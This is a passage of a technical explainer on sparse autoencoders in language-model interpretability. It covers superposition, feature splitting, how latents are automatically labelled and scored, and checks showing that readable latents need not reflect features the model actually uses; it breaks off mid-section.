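# Feature splitting and the naming of features in language models

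## What is a feature, and how does a sparse autoencoder look for one?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. Its developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns, so they cannot look up how it arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computations inside such networks. One of its main strategies is to break a model's internal activity into *features*, each standing for one property of the text, and to give each a plain name such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "error in code". The best-known tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns a dictionary of candidate features. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and in a larger one a single broad entry is often replaced by several narrower ones. This is called *feature splitting*, and it raises the question of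 how much the names describe the model and how much they describe the dictionary.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called an activation vector. In a transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, a layer has two parts: an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, which passes from layer to layer. A list of $n$ numbers is a point in an $n$-dimensional space, so we can describe directions in that space and the angles between them. A neuron is one coordinate of the vector inside an MLP.

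A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, in which case it is called *polysemantic*. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer learns very little from seeing this neuron active, and anyone who edits it risks disturbing how the model handles all four kinds of text.

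Researchers have therefore looked for a better unit than the neuron, which they call a feature, but it has been hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and committed to none. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and causally affects it. In the looser sense that is ordinarily used, a feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space.

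That last step is the *linear representation hypothesis*. In symbols, an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum

$$x \approx \sum_j a_j w_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the fixed direction of feature $j$ and $a_j$ is how strongly the property is present in the current input. The idea is older than chatbots. In early word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen". *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts for which later researchers have found directions in large models. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have such directions, from a strong one, that all do. The weak version has good support. The strong one faces a number of counterexamples, among them concepts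 that seem to need several interacting dimensions.

### Superposition

A space of $n$ dimensions can hold at most $n$ features if each feature's direction must be perpendicular to all the others. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by letting these directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when the features were present most of the time, but when they were rare, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

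Rarity matters because overlap only does harm when two features occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two on/off features share a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive $h$ means the first feature is present, and a negative $h$ means the second is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel to zero. If each occurs independently on 1% of inputs, this happens on one input in 10,000. Recovering the two values requires a nonlinear step that treats positive and negative numbers differently. The best linear readout of $h$ captures only half the variance of either feature, however rare the two become.

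Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because if there are more features than neurons, each neuron has to take part in several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. If two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions still do not overlap. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a network has one on/off neuron and each input carries one of four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition.

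The toy models show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks. Researchers now dispute this. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the field's original evidence, while Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP.

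### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions drawn from a very long list, one can try to work out the list from a large sample of activations. Standard methods such as principal component analysis find at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find more. The researcher runs the unchanged language model over a large body of text and records the activation vectors at one chosen place. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The autoencoder then learns to rebuild each vector from a small number of parts.

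It has an encoder and a decoder, written here as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write them:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f(x)$ with one entry per *latent*, the name for a single unit of the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero. In the simplest design it is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's column of $W^{\text{dec}}$, its *decoder direction*, and adds up the results. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

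$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the use of many latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty.

In a toy example, the activation is $x = (2.9,\ 1.2,\ 0.1)$, the decoder bias is zero, and the dictionary has four latents, one more than the space has dimensions.

| Latent | Encoder weights | Encoder bias | Before ReLU | Activation | Decoder direction |
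|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −0.75, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1.25, 0) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 | (0, 0, 1) |
| 4 | (0, −1, 0) | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | (0, −1, 0) |

Two latents are active, and the decoder adds their contributions:

$$\hat{x} = 2.0\,(1,0,0) + 1.5\,(0.6,0.8,0) = (2.9,\ 1.2,\ 0).$$

The reconstruction misses only the 0.1 in the last coordinate, a squared error of 0.01. Latent 3 could have supplied it, but its negative bias keeps it at zero for a value this small. If latents 1 and 2 were named "French" and "legal text", we would read this activation as a French legal text, with a small remainder that the dictionary doesn't explain.

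### Three ways to enforce sparsity

The original design penalises the sum of the activations, the L1 norm, which is $2.0 + 1.5 = 3.5$ in the example. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.7 and the whole loss is 0.71. The number of active latents, two in this example, would be the more obvious choice of penalty, but gradient descent cannot minimise it directly because a small change in the weights almost never changes a count. The average number of active latents over many inputs is the autoencoder's *L0*.

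This substitute creates two problems. First, an autoencoder could halve its penalty without becoming any sparser by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Researchers prevent this by fixing each decoder direction at length one. That does not prevent the second problem, shrinkage. If latent 1 falls from 2.0 to 1.95, the squared error rises by 0.0025 while the penalty falls by 0.01. The loss improves even though the reconstruction is worse, so L1 training systematically understates how strongly latents are active.

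A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest values on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. With $k = 2$, the example comes out as before. The drawback is that a comma gets as many active latents as a dense technical term. A variant called BatchTopK instead fixes the average number over a batch of inputs. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, setting values below it to zero and leaving values above it unchanged. In the table, latent 3's bias of −0.5 would turn a true value of 2 into 1.5, whereas a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 would leave it at 2. JumpReLU training penalises the L0 count itself, using an approximate gradient. Barez and colleagues find no variant that is best in all settings, and caution that a better trade-off between error and sparsity does not reliably improve performance on downstream tasks.

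All of these designs can produce *dead latents*, which never or almost never fire and so waste space in the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues periodically reset their dead latents to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Shi and colleagues report that up to 90% of latents died in very wide TopK autoencoders when researchers took no countermeasures. In a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4, researchers held the figure to 7% by initializing the encoder better and adding a loss term that trains dead latents on the remaining reconstruction error.

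### Latents, features and the choice of width

A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild vectors accurately from a few parts. It is a further hypothesis that those parts are also properties the language model represents, so it helps to distinguish two terms. A *feature* belongs to the language model, while a *latent* belongs to the autoencoder's dictionary and may match one feature, several, a piece of one, or none. Many papers call both "features", which makes it easy to assume the match without showing it.

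The same goes for the *width* of the dictionary, its number of latents. The researcher sets this number before training begins, and the number of features in the model, if there is such a number, remains unknown. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries from 512 to 131,072 latents wide on the same 512 neurons. Leask and colleagues trained eight on one layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 768 dimensions in its residual stream, doubling the width each time:

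| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

The error falls at every doubling of width in this range, though by less each time, while L0 stays in the low forties from 3,072 latents upward. There is therefore no width here at which the error stops falling because the dictionary has found everything. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective, and they advise trying several widths to see which suits the task.

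### Tools for checking a latent

Researchers use a few standard measures to judge whether a latent matches a feature. One is *cosine similarity*, which compares two directions by dividing the dot product of their vectors by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Decoder directions 1 and 2 in the toy dictionary have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

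A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that predicts one property, such as whether a text is French, from a model's activations. Unlike an autoencoder, it needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a property that someone has already thought of. A *k-sparse probe* may use only $k$ latents or neurons, which tests whether the property is represented in a few units or spread across many. Leask and colleagues used $k = 1$ and $k = 50$. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A linear probe can also miss information that is present. In the case of two features sharing one number, it would do badly on both, although a nonlinear readout recovers them almost perfectly.

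*Precision* (P) is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and *recall* (R) is the share of true cases on which it fires. Suppose 100 tokens in a sample are French and a latent fires on 80 tokens, 60 of them French. Its precision is 60/80, or 0.75, and its recall is 60/100, or 0.6. The *F1 score* combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, which is about 0.67 here. It is high only when both precision and recall are high.

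These measures are all correlational, so researchers intervene on the model to get causal evidence. *Ablation* removes a unit's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measures how the model's output changes. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which ablating a single neuron that detects French text raised the loss of a model with 70 million parameters by 8%. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a unit can detect something well and still have little effect on the output.

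*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations, or subtracting it, and checking whether the model's text moves towards the concept or away from it. The direction may be a latent's decoder direction, or the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) traces a weakness of the second method to superposition. With a finite set of examples, the direction can pick up other properties that happen to accompany the intended one, and the steered text may then change for reasons unrelated to the concept the direction is named after.

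## How does a feature get a name, and how is the name tested?

Training gives each latent in a dictionary a number, such as 31,164,353, but no name. The largest dictionaries hold tens of millions of latents, and in practice a language model does most of the labelling. It reads a few dozen snippets of text on which a latent fired and writes a short description, the *label*, which is a hypothesis about what the latent responds to. Bricken and colleagues wrote in 2023 that to confirm such a hypothesis, a researcher should be able to interpret both when the latent is active and what it does to later layers, and the two interpretations should agree. Most automated labelling checks only when the latent is active.

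### Writing the label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built an open version of automated interpretability, the usual procedure for naming features. They ran language models over 10 million tokens of web text and recorded where each latent fired. For each latent, they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the active tokens and listed the activation strengths after each snippet. An *explainer* model, Llama 3.1 70B, then described the pattern. One latent fired on phrases such as "will return to", "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".

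This only works if the latent fires often enough in the sample. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, 15% of latents never fired on the web text. On text closer to the dictionary's training data, the figure was 1%. So a latent can look useless, or get a one-sided label, because of the text in the sample.

### Scoring the label

A second model, the *scorer*, reads the label and tries to predict how the latent behaves on held-out text. There are three common versions of this test. Paulo and colleagues compared their costs, with Llama 70B as the scorer and 100 examples per latent, and checked them against human ratings of 81 labels:

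| Test | What the scorer predicts from the label | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How strongly the latent fires on each token | 0.60 | $3,600–18,700 |
| Detection | Whether it fires anywhere in a snippet | 0.59 | $588 |
| Fuzzing | Whether the marked tokens are the ones it fires on | 0.69 | $676 |

By one estimate, writing labels for a million latents costs $200, and checking them costs roughly 30 times as much, even with the cheaper tests.

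SAEBench, a public benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a form of detection. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), the scorer predicts whether the latent fired on each held-out text, and the score is the share of correct predictions. The meaning of this score depends heavily on which texts are in the test. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the example of a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. If so, a scorer with the label "Socrates" gets a perfect score by predicting that the latent never fires, even though the label misses Los Angeles. Evaluators avoid this by adding texts on which the latent does fire, and they have usually favoured those on which it fires most strongly.

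### Specificity, sensitivity and causal effect

A name like "Golden Gate Bridge" implies three things, and each needs its own test. *Specificity* (precision) means the text is about the bridge when the latent fires. *Sensitivity* (recall) means the latent fires when the text is about the bridge. *Causal effect* means raising or lowering the latent changes the model's behaviour in the way you would expect from the name.

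A latent can easily have one of these properties without the others. One that fired only on the bridge's name in English guidebooks would be perfectly specific but very insensitive. Reading any number of its activating texts would not reveal its insensitivity, because those texts don't include the cases it misses.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, ran all three tests on a latent from Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They had trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model, and the bridge latent comes from the largest dictionary.

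To measure specificity, they took roughly 1,000 activations of the latent and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each text matched the proposed description. The texts with strong activations all matched it closely. Some texts with weaker activations were about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere.

They did not measure sensitivity in a comparable way, but they did run what they called a basic check. They took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Russian, Korean, Vietnamese and Greek, and removed any English in parentheses. In every case the bridge latent had the highest average activation of any latent in the dictionary, so it tracks more than an English phrase. But the check used only a handful of sentences, and the opening line of an encyclopedia entry is about the easiest case one could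 pick.

For the causal test, they clamped the latent, holding it at 10 times its maximum observed activation while the model wrote, and the model began to identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This supports the researchers' interpretation because they had formed it only from texts where the latent was active, then tested it on conversations where the latent would otherwise have been inactive, so the result could have contradicted it. The test shows what the direction can do at an activation far above any in the data, but it is a poor guide to what the direction does at ordinary strength.

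### From "typo" to "errors in code"

The second latent, from the 1-million dictionary, shows how a researcher can narrow a label by trying to break it. Templeton and colleagues first saw it fire almost continuously after a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. Several labels would fit that observation, so they went through them:

- If it were a Python latent, it should not fire on similar bugs in other languages. It fired on them in C and in Scheme.
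- If it were a general typo detector, it should fire on misspellings in English prose. It did not.
- If it were a detector of typos in code, it should ignore code that is correctly spelled but wrong. It fired on division by zero and on invalid input to a function.

The remaining label was "errors in code". Each step used a text chosen to distinguish between two candidate labels, which is a much harder test than collecting more examples that fit the first guess.

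The researchers then used steering to test whether the latent affects the model's output. When they clamped it to a high value on bug-free code, the model produced an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on code with a bug, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. When they also added an extra prompt symbol at the end, indicating that a new line of code follows, the negative clamp made the model rewrite the code correctly. They warn that this last result is sensitive to the prompt's details.

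Again, they did not establish sensitivity, meaning that the latent fires on all kinds of coding error, and they suspect that many other latents cover other kinds. So the evidence supports "fires on a broad variety of errors in code", which is a weaker claim than "the model's representation of errors in code", and the short label doesn't distinguish the two.

### Random latents and random neurons

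Templeton and colleagues chose the bridge latent and three others because they had straightforward interpretations, so these four can't show what a typical latent is like. To find out, the team drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random, had Claude 3 Opus write a label for each, and had it predict held-out activations from the label. The latents were significantly more interpretable on average and also rated higher for specificity. When the team inspected 50 of each by hand, the latents were again more interpretable, because the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

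The latents also differed from individual neurons. For 82% of a random subset of latents, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent. This makes a good case for preferring latents to neurons, although neurons are a weak baseline.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

People usually learn about a latent from the texts on which it fires most strongly. Public displays, including those in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tend to show the top 20 or so. Almost any latent seems easiest to interpret on those texts.

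Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for why specificity falls at lower activations. Strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The dictionary might separate features imperfectly, overlapping directions might interfere, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that only shows when activations are weak. They don't choose between these explanations, and argue that weak activations matter less because strong ones have the most influence on behaviour. That argument is reasonable for steering, but less reassuring for someone using the latent as a detector, who has to decide what a weak signal means.

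Paulo and colleagues tested how the choice of examples affects the label by comparing, for more than 500 latents, labels written from the top activations with labels written from examples across the whole activation range. They scored both on 100 non-activating texts and 100 activating ones, ten from each tenth of the range. Labels from the top examples were more concise and better at rejecting text on which the latent does not fire, but they missed more of the text on which it does, increasingly so at weaker activations. Labels from the whole range missed less, though some were too broad to mean much. An evaluator who used only the strongest activations to write and score labels would not see how much the top-example labels miss at weaker ones.

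A yes-or-no test also doesn't measure how strongly a latent activates. Zhang and Wang therefore show the scorer three texts, one each from a latent's low, middle and high activations, and ask it to rank them using only the label. A random guess gets the full order right one time in six. They tried this on more than 600 sparse autoencoders, grouping latents by their average share of the total activation. The quarter with the largest share scored 61.8%, against 64.1% for the rest. The latents that account for most of the activity therefore have slightly worse labels, although two of the seven architectures did not show this gap.

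### How often are labels wrong?

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit and gives each label four scores. *Clarity* measures whether text that a model writes from the label activates the latent more than ordinary text does. The score is $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the latent more, so $p = 0.9$ gives 0.8. *Responsiveness* makes the same comparison on natural text that a model has rated for the concept. *Purity* measures whether strong activations are exclusive to the concept, and *faithfulness* measures how much steering raises the share of outputs that contain the concept.

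They scored 1,000 randomly chosen latents from each of two dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent they compared the label on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, with one they wrote using improved prompts:

| Labels | Dictionary width | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia | 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
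| Neuronpedia | 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Improved | 16,000 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Improved | 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Better prompts helped a good deal, so some of the problem lies in the labels rather than the latents. Clarity was the weak point, as one example shows. A latent responded to the expression "under someone's belt", as in having experience under one's belt, but its label was "belt". That label is enough to pick out the right snippets from random ones, but anyone who uses it to write new test sentences will write about trousers, and the latent won't fire.

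This may also explain a disagreement about dictionary width. Paulo and colleagues found higher label scores in dictionaries with more latents, while all four scores in the table fall or barely hold steady as the dictionary grows. A rough label is enough to tell activating text from random text, and a narrow latent may make that easier, but writing text that activates the latent requires a precise label. Puri and colleagues suspect that wider dictionaries contain finer concepts, which are harder for the explainer to describe.

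Wrong labels also occur in practical work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a study that used single latents as classifiers and had GPT-4o label the best one for each task. Some labels fitted the task, some were incorrect, and some latents did well despite having no apparent connection to the subject. One latent fired on "living room" in English but not on the French equivalent. The Golden Gate Bridge latent passed this kind of cross-language check, but that doesn't mean other latents will.

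### Measuring sensitivity

Templeton and colleagues wrote that sensitivity is hard to measure because it is difficult to produce text about a concept in an unbiased way, and because the latent may represent something narrower than its label. In the second case, the latent might fail to fire on text that matches the label because the label is too broad.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid the second problem by leaving the label out. They give GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets on which a latent fires and ask for ten new texts of the same kind. Sensitivity is the share of those new texts on which the latent fires. In early trials they also put an automatically generated label in the prompt, which made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. After reading samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general.

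The main test used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Most latents were quite sensitive, but some missed many relevant texts despite scoring well on the usual measure, the label score. Of the 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts resembling their own examples, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. In some such cases a more specific latent fires instead, a pattern known as absorption.

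Some generated texts might have failed to activate the latent because they were poor examples. To check this, human annotators judged texts without knowing where they came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that had activated it. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latent rather than to poor texts.

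Average sensitivity also fell with width, from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. These figures may well overstate sensitivity in the wider dictionaries, because Tian and colleagues could only test latents that fired at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened snippets. These requirements excluded 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, so the rare and context-dependent latents went untested.

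### Labels from the output side

All the labels so far come from what activates a latent, but some latents are better labeled by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues describe one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The texts that activate it have no simple description, because what they have in common is that such a word is likely to come next.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from the output instead, in two ways. *VocabProj* takes the latent's decoder direction $v$ and computes

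$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The explainer then reads the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. *TokenChange* runs the model on 32 random prompts, clamps the latent to a high value, and lists the tokens whose scores changed most. VocabProj is very cheap, since it needs no text at all, but only TokenChange actually intervenes on the model.

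Researchers tested each label against the model's output by steering the model with the latent and, separately, with two random others. A judge model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so chance is one in three. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, the judge picked the correct set 49.2% of the time with ordinary labels, which come from activating text, 56.5% with VocabProj labels and 54.9% with TokenChange labels. Ordinary labels therefore predict what a latent does better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

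They also ran a lenient input test. A label passed if five sentences written to fit it activated the latent more, on average, than five neutral ones. Ordinary labels passed for only about 57% of the latents. Giving the explainer both the activating snippets and the VocabProj tokens raised this to 66.9%, so information about outputs also improved the description of inputs.

The two sides can combine, as in one of their latents that fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war, which makes sense given phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". When they compared input and output labels by hand for 100 latents whose labels had passed both tests, 41% of the pairs were similar and 13% had no clear relation. In the remaining 46%, the output label was either more general or described a different aspect of the same latent.

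Output labels can also help find inputs that activate latents that appear dead. The researchers took latents that had never fired in Neuronpedia's data and built prompts from the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. They got 62% of those in the residual stream to fire, and 9.1% of those in MLP layers.

### How far to trust a score

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) tested how repeatable label scores are by scoring the same latents several times while changing one part of the procedure at a time: the body of text, the random draw of examples, the explainer, or the wording of the label. They report the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents, where 1 is perfectly reliable and anything under 0.5 is poor. When they redrew only the examples, from the same text, this share was 0.18 for detection in one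 model and 0.07 in the other, and about zero for simulation. The ten highest-scoring latents on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on the next no more than chance would predict.

Averages over many latents were much more stable. But the choice of autoencoder architecture accounted for at most 11% of the variation, less than the procedural choices did together, so a difference between two papers' averages may come from differences in test procedure. Fuzzing scores were erratic even when only the wording of the label changed, although fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in the comparison by Paulo and colleagues. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes scoring latents without written labels, because each step of label-writing adds choices that can affect the result.

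A high score may not require the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small. The program that built the test items had marked an average of 1.9 tokens in the true examples and 3.6 in the false ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the false examples, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true and on false examples) of 0.969, while the language models that read the label reached 0.838. Simulation can also score well without the label. The stored snippets are 17 tokens long and usually centred on the strongest activation, so always guessing the ninth token gives a correlation of 0.732.

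When Chen rebuilt the items so that the marks no longer revealed the answer, the accuracy of the Llama scorer hardly changed, which suggests that it had not been relying on the marks. The labels also carry information. On freshly cut text, predictions by a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it was given the real label and 0.013 when it was given another latent's label. But a score like 0.84 is hard to interpret on its own, both because of the leak and because dictionaries trained on random networks also score well. Chen recommends that researchers report, beside every label score, the best score that a rule can get on the same items without using the label.

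## Does a readable latent prove that the model uses that feature?

A high label score means that someone who reads the label can predict when the latent fires. It doesn't show that the language model learned the feature in training, or that the model's output depends on the feature. One direct check is to run the same procedure on an untrained network.

### Dictionaries trained on random transformers

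In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 latents from each autoencoder, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing. The random copies cannot predict text, yet in many settings the labels for their latents scored about as well as those for the trained models. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues, whose label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

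In a control condition, each token got a fresh random vector every time it occurred, and the scores fell to near chance, so the scorer was not simply approving everything. The random networks contain something for a dictionary to find, and it probably comes from the text. Each word still has its own vector in a random transformer, and the random layers change that vector without erasing which word it came from, so a latent can fire only on "Tuesday" and be easy to label correctly.

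Heap and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model. Suppose that an activation is a sparse sum, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z.$$

The directions are new, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an autoencoder has the same kind of structure to find. In further toy experiments, random networks with nonlinear steps seemed to make their inputs even sparser. The researchers do not settle which effect matters more in transformers.

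Heap and colleagues found one clear difference between the trained and random models, in how widely each latent's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew with depth, as you would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models, it tended to be lower, with latents responding to one token or a handful, and it did not grow with depth. The Golden Gate Bridge latent fired in several languages, which a latent for a single token could not do, so this difference counts in its favour. Heap and colleagues say that dictionaries for trained models may well capture more than dictionaries for random ones, but that an average label score doesn't show this.

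Other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares dictionaries for SmolLM2-135M, a small open model, with dictionaries that EleutherAI trained by the same recipe on a random copy. On a measure of how unevenly a dictionary's directions cover the activation space, the random copy stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, while the trained model was above it in all ten layers, though this comparison covers only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a search for readable features among a model's raw dimensions, without using a dictionary. Across three untrained models, the search produced one hit in 600 attempts, and the tokens in that hit had nothing obvious in common.

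### Good reconstruction without recovery

Accurate reconstruction, like a readable label, does not prove that a dictionary has found the right parts, even if it rebuilds activations from 20 parts at a time. Nobody can check whether the parts are right in a real model, because nobody has the true list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial activations made from a list the researchers had written themselves.

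The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them, switched on independently. They trained dictionaries of four designs: TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size together. Every dictionary had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. These were the correct values for the synthetic data, but researchers would have to guess them for a real model. For each true feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it. They measured reconstruction by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than always guessing the average activation.

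When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a decoder direction with cosine similarity above 0.8.

Features in real text are not equally common, so in a second version each feature's chance of being active ranged from about three in a million to 6%. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for half of all firings, and the most common 9% for about 59%. A dictionary can therefore miss most of the features, the rarer ones, with little effect on its reconstruction.

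This test may be unusually crowded. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a typical feature has a neighbour at a cosine similarity of a little under 0.4. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, which lowers the figure to about 0.15. Its artificial features are also more realistic, since some tend to occur together and others form hierarchies, such as a breed of dog under "dog". Recovery was better but still incomplete. The best design reached an F1 score of about 0.88 as a detector of the true features, while linear probes trained with the true labels averaged 0.97. Matching Pursuit, the design with the best reconstruction, recovered the features poorly. As the features became more tightly packed, it explained more of the variance but matched fewer of them.

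In both tests, every feature is a direction by construction, so a false linear representation hypothesis can't explain any failures. It is less clear which design recovers features best. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka did, but when Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four designs on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last and TopK first. The two teams used different training settings and averaged their recovery scores differently.

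### Freezing half of the dictionary

Real models need another approach, because there is no answer key. Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, and alongside them dictionaries in which they held one part at random values:

- With a *frozen decoder*, each latent's direction is random and never changes. Training can adjust only when the latent fires and how strongly.
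- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but it must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the encoder weights that determine which inputs activate a latent are random. Training adjusts the firing threshold and the decoder.

If the usual metrics measure whether a dictionary has learned real features, the fully trained version should score much higher than the frozen ones. In the headline comparison, the scores were close. The frozen versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for full training, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for *causal editing*, described below. But these figures take the best frozen version on each metric. The 0.69 comes from a frozen decoder whose random directions were drawn to match the overall spread of real activations, and the 0.73 comes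 from a soft-frozen decoder.

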